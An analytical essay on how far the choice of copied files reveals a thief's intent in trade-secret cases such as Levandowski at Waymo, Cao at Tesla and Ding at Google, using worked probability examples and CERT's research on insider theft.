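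Cao admitted uploading Tesla files and making compressed archives of Autopilot code, but denied that this was trade secret theft. He said he had intended to delete the files, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla, Ex-Staffer Reach Settlement Over Alleged Autopilot Source Code Theft*.

Tesla did not sue XPeng but did seek evidence from it. The South China Morning Post's *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations* reported XPeng's statement that two years of these requests had produced nothing substantive against it. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* says that a neutral examiner compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in XPeng's driver-assistance system. In April 2021 Cao settled with Tesla, apologised and agreed to make a token payment.

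A comparison of code is good evidence against the more serious suspicion, that XPeng was shipping Tesla's software, but it cannot rule out that Cao reread Tesla's files at home and learned from them.

### Who made the selection narrow

The insiders in these cases were accused of copying files in bulk rather than selecting a few modules. Levandowski downloaded 9.7 gigabytes, only 2 of them from the LiDAR directories, although he ran the LiDAR team and Waymo's suit was about LiDAR. Tesla accused Cao of copying everything related to Autopilot. Xuechen Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire code base, and Linwei Ding took more than a thousand of Google's documents.

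The accusers chose the short lists of files in these cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), lists 33 files, 26 of them from a laser hardware directory in the design repository. Levandowski had downloaded more than 500 times as many files from that repository as the 26 listed, but someone who read only the list would think he had picked out laser circuits. In the Ding case, too, prosecutors based their charges on a small fraction of the documents. Prosecutors pick items they can prove are trade secrets, and readers can easily mistake that selection for the defendant's.

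Before calling a selection narrow, an examiner needs to know everything the person took and everything they could have taken. Taking ten of the twelve files in a folder shows very little about intent, but taking ten files scattered across unrelated projects, out of ten thousand available, would call for an explanation.

Copying everything doesn't show a lack of purpose, so the contrast between strategic and random theft is misleading. Storage is cheap, and a thief with a clear plan can take a whole repository and sort through it later, without leaving a trail of searches at work. Judging by how Levandowski had taken the files, Alsup thought it would "strain credulity" to suppose that he hadn't meant to use them.

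When the evidence is a module inside a finished product, someone chose that module. But a company can choose a module for strategic reasons without stealing it, as Naver did with Qwen's published vision encoder.

### People copy what they work on

The main objection to inferring intent from the choice of files is that employees mostly copy the files they use every day. The strength of this objection depends on how often someone who did not intend to help a rival would copy the same files. Such a person may still have broken company rules by keeping a backup or a record of past work.

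Suppose that 100 employees have copied confidential files, 20 of them strategically and 80 innocently. A copier chosen at random then has a 20% chance of having acted strategically. Suppose also that 16 of the 20 strategic copiers took files mainly from one valuable module.

If the module has nothing to do with the employee's job, perhaps only 10% of innocent copiers, or eight of 80, would make the same selection. Of the 24 people who make it, 16 are strategic, so the probability that the employee copied strategically rises from 20% to 67%.

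If the employee works on the module daily, an innocent copier might show the selection 70% of the time. That makes 56 innocent copiers and 16 strategic ones, so the probability that the employee copied strategically rises only to 16 in 72, or 22%.

The same calculation in odds is:

odds after = odds before × (rate among strategic copiers ÷ rate among innocent copiers)

In these two examples, the odds of 1 to 4 are multiplied by 8 and by about 1.14.

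| Innocent copiers who would show the selection | Number out of 80 | Probability of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 30% | 24 | 40% |
| 70% | 56 | 22% |
| 80% | 64 | 20% |
| 90% | 72 | 18% |

In the last row, the choice of files is slight evidence against a strategic purpose. This could be the case if people with a plan tended to look beyond their own projects.

All these rates are invented, and a different starting probability would change the results. If other evidence had already put the probability of strategy at 50%, a selection from the employee's daily work would raise it to 53%. The increase is small from either starting probability because innocent people make such a selection almost as often.

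The case of Sameer Kshirsagar, a Waymo manager who negotiated with LiDAR suppliers, shows how hard it is to infer intent from a narrow selection of files. He exported five documents in June and July 2016 and left to join Levandowski's company in late July. The timing looks bad, but a manager in his position would export documents in an ordinary month too. Kshirsagar swore that he had exported them for his job, had taken no copies with him and had used nothing from them since.

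Levandowski ran the team whose designs were in the repository and may have been entitled to open them, but he had to seek them out rather than just copy files he already had at hand. Employees had to email an administrator for a username and password, and he had to look up how to log in, which a regular user would not have needed to do.

### Why the files usually fit

A match between the files and a rival's needs is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because companies hire people for what they know. Cao moved from computer vision at Tesla to a team working on camera perception at XPeng, so his old work files would have suited the new job whether or not he meant to use them there. Among AI developers, a match is almost guaranteed because most of them train the same kind of model, which makes training code from one relevant to the others.

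Accusers also tend to work out what the rival needed after seeing the evidence. In December 2016, a supplier accidentally included a Waymo employee in an email with drawings of a circuit board for Uber. Waymo's expert witness used those drawings and a statement Otto had made to Nevada regulators to predict that Uber's sensor would use Waymo's patented single-lens design. The sensor did not use that design, and Judge Alsup described the expert as "flat-out wrong".

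An examiner can reduce this risk by asking an engineer who has not seen the list of files to write down what the rival lacked at the time. The examiner should then count both the files that fit that description and those that don't, such as the Google chip designs in Ding's case.

A good fit between the copied files and a rival's needs is evidence of intent only if the person knew of those needs before copying. In the Levandowski and Ding cases, the evidence on this point comes from conversations and their dates. Levandowski had talked about Uber's interest in LiDAR months before the big download. His discussions with Uber executives began that autumn and intensified in the same month as the download. Ding had uploaded most of the documents in his case before anyone is known to have mentioned a plan for a supercomputer.

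### Four conclusions that need different evidence

Even a convincing selection of files shows only that the person chose them deliberately. Logs are the best evidence of deliberate choice, particularly if they show that the person searched for one project and passed over others that were easier to reach.

To show that the person meant to use the material commercially, an investigator needs evidence such as a business plan, a pitch to investors or a record that the files were opened after the person left. People can choose files deliberately for other purposes. Whoever leaked LLaMA, for example, chose a particular model and then gave it away.

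Showing that the files were meant for a particular rival takes further evidence, most obviously messages between that rival and the person who took them. Apple's allegation that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring components to interviews would, if proved, be such evidence. A rival's precautions can also be evidence. Before buying Otto, Uber had a forensics firm examine Levandowski's files and devices, apparently because it expected Waymo to sue. Alsup concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had Waymo's files.

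A chip specification is equally useful to a private company and a government laboratory, so stealing one does not show that the thief intended to benefit a state. Proving that intent requires separate evidence of what the thief intended at the time of the theft. The espionage case against Ding failed largely because of this timing requirement.

One of these conclusions can be true when another is not. A spy may want to help a government without having any commercial purpose. The gang that auctioned Mercor's data wanted money but had no particular buyer in mind.

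| Case | Material | How it came to light | How it ended | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Waymo | 14,000 design files and at least 20 documents | Colleagues left to join him, and Google checked the logs | Guilty plea on one document, 18-month sentence, pardon | Use for a particular rival, which he admitted for that document |
| Cao, Tesla | Autopilot source code | Unclear | Settlement, apology and token payment | Deliberate copying, purpose not shown |
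| Ding, Google | 1,255 documents on AI data centres | A tip about his start-up | Theft convictions; judge rejected espionage; both sides are appealing | Commercial use; intent to benefit a state not shown |
| Li, xAI | Allegedly the entire code base | Routine review of logs | Restraining order; xAI lost its suit against OpenAI | Deliberate copying, according to xAI's account of his admission |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged recordings of meetings | Staff found a recorder | Not guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 | Nothing proved; prosecutors allege a deliberate choice of room |
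| LLaMA, Meta | Model weights | Public download link | No visible action in the first days | Deliberate release, no sign of a rival |
| Miqu, Mistral | Weights of an old model | Public download link | Mistral asked for credit | Deliberate release, no sign of a rival |
| OpenAI's forum | Details from employees' posts | Unclear | OpenAI told its staff and board | Purpose unknown |
| Mercor | Company data, exact contents unconfirmed | Malicious code in LiteLLM, then a gang's auction | Meta suspended its work with Mercor | Commercial use, no particular rival |

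Levandowski's case is the only one in which the evidence establishes use for a particular rival, and he supplied much of that evidence himself. The outcomes in the table also rest on different standards of proof. Ding's jury needed proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Cao's settlement left his purpose unresolved.

### What CERT found about insiders

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has studied insider crime since 2002. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, analyses 35 cases in detail. CERT found one distinct pattern in almost every case of insider sabotage, but two overlapping patterns in the theft of intellectual property, according to a chapter of its guide on InformIT. An "Entitled Independent" acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. An "Ambitious Leader" recruits other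 insiders to steal for some larger purpose. CERT's cases divided about equally between the two.

TechTarget's *Insider threats* attributes the entitlement to the person's own contribution. An engineer who spent three years on a module may come to think of it as partly his own. This strengthens the access objection, because it means many real thieves also take only what they worked on. An investigator should expect to find a folder of the employee's own code whether the person is an Entitled Independent or only wanted a souvenir.

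A leader who plans a theft can ask each recruit for a part that the others cannot reach, so the stolen files together may cover more of the system than any one recruit works on. If three people from different teams each copied one piece of the same system and then joined the same start-up, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

Levandowski fits parts of both patterns. He had helped found the project, and Waymo employees followed him to his new company. Waymo's logs showed two of them, Kshirsagar and an engineer named Radu Raduta, had exported eight documents between them. But Kshirsagar denied taking anything, and Alsup did not find that Levandowski had organised a joint theft.

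CERT also found that insiders who take intellectual property often do so within about a month of leaving. This timing helps a security team decide whose logs to read, but it is less useful for judging motive, because innocent employees also collect their files when they leave.

The bigger limitation is that CERT studied only thieves. Its cases can show how many thieves felt entitled to their work, but an investigator also needs to know how many honest engineers do, and many probably do. TechTarget warned that an employee with these characteristics is not necessarily a malicious insider.

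### The signs that add most to a selection

Searches outside a person's own work are especially informative because the access objection doesn't apply to them. In the example above, 16 strategic and 56 innocent copiers had taken files from a module they worked on daily. Suppose that half of the strategic copiers and 5% of the innocent ones had also searched for projects they had no part in. Among the copiers who made such searches, eight would be strategic and about three innocent, so the probability that a copier was strategic would rise from 22% to 74%. The usual innocent explanation is curiosity, which an investigator can test by checking whether the person had always browsed widely or had started only recently.

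Copying a component along with all its dependencies can also suggest an intent to make it work elsewhere. A software module usually needs particular libraries, settings and data formats to run, and a hardware design needs instructions for assembly and testing. Someone who only wanted a record of past work could do without most of these.

The best example is again Levandowski. On 4 January 2016, more than three weeks after he downloaded the circuit designs, he took four sets of instructions from a separate store of documents. Two explained how to calibrate Waymo's long-range sensor, one explained how to check its laser, and the fourth was a manual for assembling and testing the short-range sensor during manufacturing. The next day he told Droz that he planned to replicate the technology. Levandowski had to fetch these instructions separately. A complete set of files is much weaker evidence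 of intent when somebody copies a whole repository, because the dependencies are copied automatically.

Copying files around the time of a job offer is some evidence of intent if the copying was unusual for that person. Levandowski downloaded files during his talks with Uber, from a repository he had not been using regularly. Tesla's case against Cao was weaker on this point. XPeng made him an offer in November 2018, but Tesla alleged that he had begun uploading files "long before he left". Copying that began well before an offer is harder to attribute to it, unless the employee and the rival were already talking. An investigator should compare the person's behaviour in the weeks before the offer with their behaviour in earlier years.

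Concealment shows that people knew they were breaking a rule, but not why they broke it. An employee who kept forbidden backups might delete the evidence out of embarrassment. Concealment is more significant when it takes effort or happens at an unusual time. Many people clear their laptops on their last day, but Levandowski wiped his laptop a week after the download, almost six weeks before he resigned.

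Later use of the files is the best sign of intent, when there is evidence of it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Levandowski admitted opening the tracking document after he had resigned from Google, when he no longer needed it for his work there.

It is harder to prove that the new employer used the files. By the time Alsup ruled, searches of Uber's servers had found none of the 14,000 files, though Waymo disputed how thorough the searches were. Few of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed had turned up in Uber's technology, and Alsup dismissed one of the 121 as "Optics 101". But he found that two details of how Uber arranged its lasers on circuit boards exactly matched Waymo's. An Uber engineer said one of these details was chosen because it was "easy to type", which Alsup did not believe. He considered the matches enough to raise serious questions, which is a lower standard than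 proof at trial.

He also pointed out that misuse might be almost impossible to trace. Levandowski could consult the files on his own devices, and Uber could attribute any sudden advance to his brilliance. Finding no stolen files at a new employer is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it sounds, particularly if the employee is senior enough to tell others what to build.

Investigators should be careful about adding these signs together, because they are often not independent. A job offer, copying many files and wiping a laptop may all follow from an ordinary decision to leave. Searching unrelated projects and opening files months later are less likely to have such an explanation.

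### Thieves who are never caught

The known cases are a poor sample of all thefts, because careless thieves are easier to catch. Suppose there are 200 thieves, half careful and half careless, and owners catch 50% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. They would catch 50 careless thieves and five careful ones, so about 91% of the known thieves would be careless, compared with half of all thieves.

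Small thefts are also easier to miss than large ones. A person who memorised one training recipe, or photographed three pages of settings, would leave little for an employer to find. The bulk copying in these cases may therefore reflect what companies notice more than what thieves want, since careful thieves could be highly selective and leave no record.

Evidence from timing has a similar problem because of how investigations begin. Google searched Levandowski's logs after his colleagues had followed him to a new company, and Ding's after hearing about his start-up. Companies have less reason to search the logs of people who copied files and stayed, or who left to teach or retire. If companies mostly investigate people who join competitors, the cases they find will overstate how often people who copy files go on to join competitors.

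Chhabria's description of Ding's theft as "feeble" may fit many thefts that reach a court, but it would not fit a well-run intelligence operation. Such an operation would try to choose only files that fall within its recruit's normal work and give the recruit an ordinary reason for each one.

A developer could at least measure how often innocent people copy files. It would have to check the logs of a random sample of its staff, including some who stayed and some who left for unrelated jobs, and count how many had copied material from their own projects. Investigators who found the same kind of folder on a suspect's laptop would learn almost nothing about whether the suspect had a plan if 70% of the innocent copiers had done so, but would have good reason to keep looking if only 10% had.
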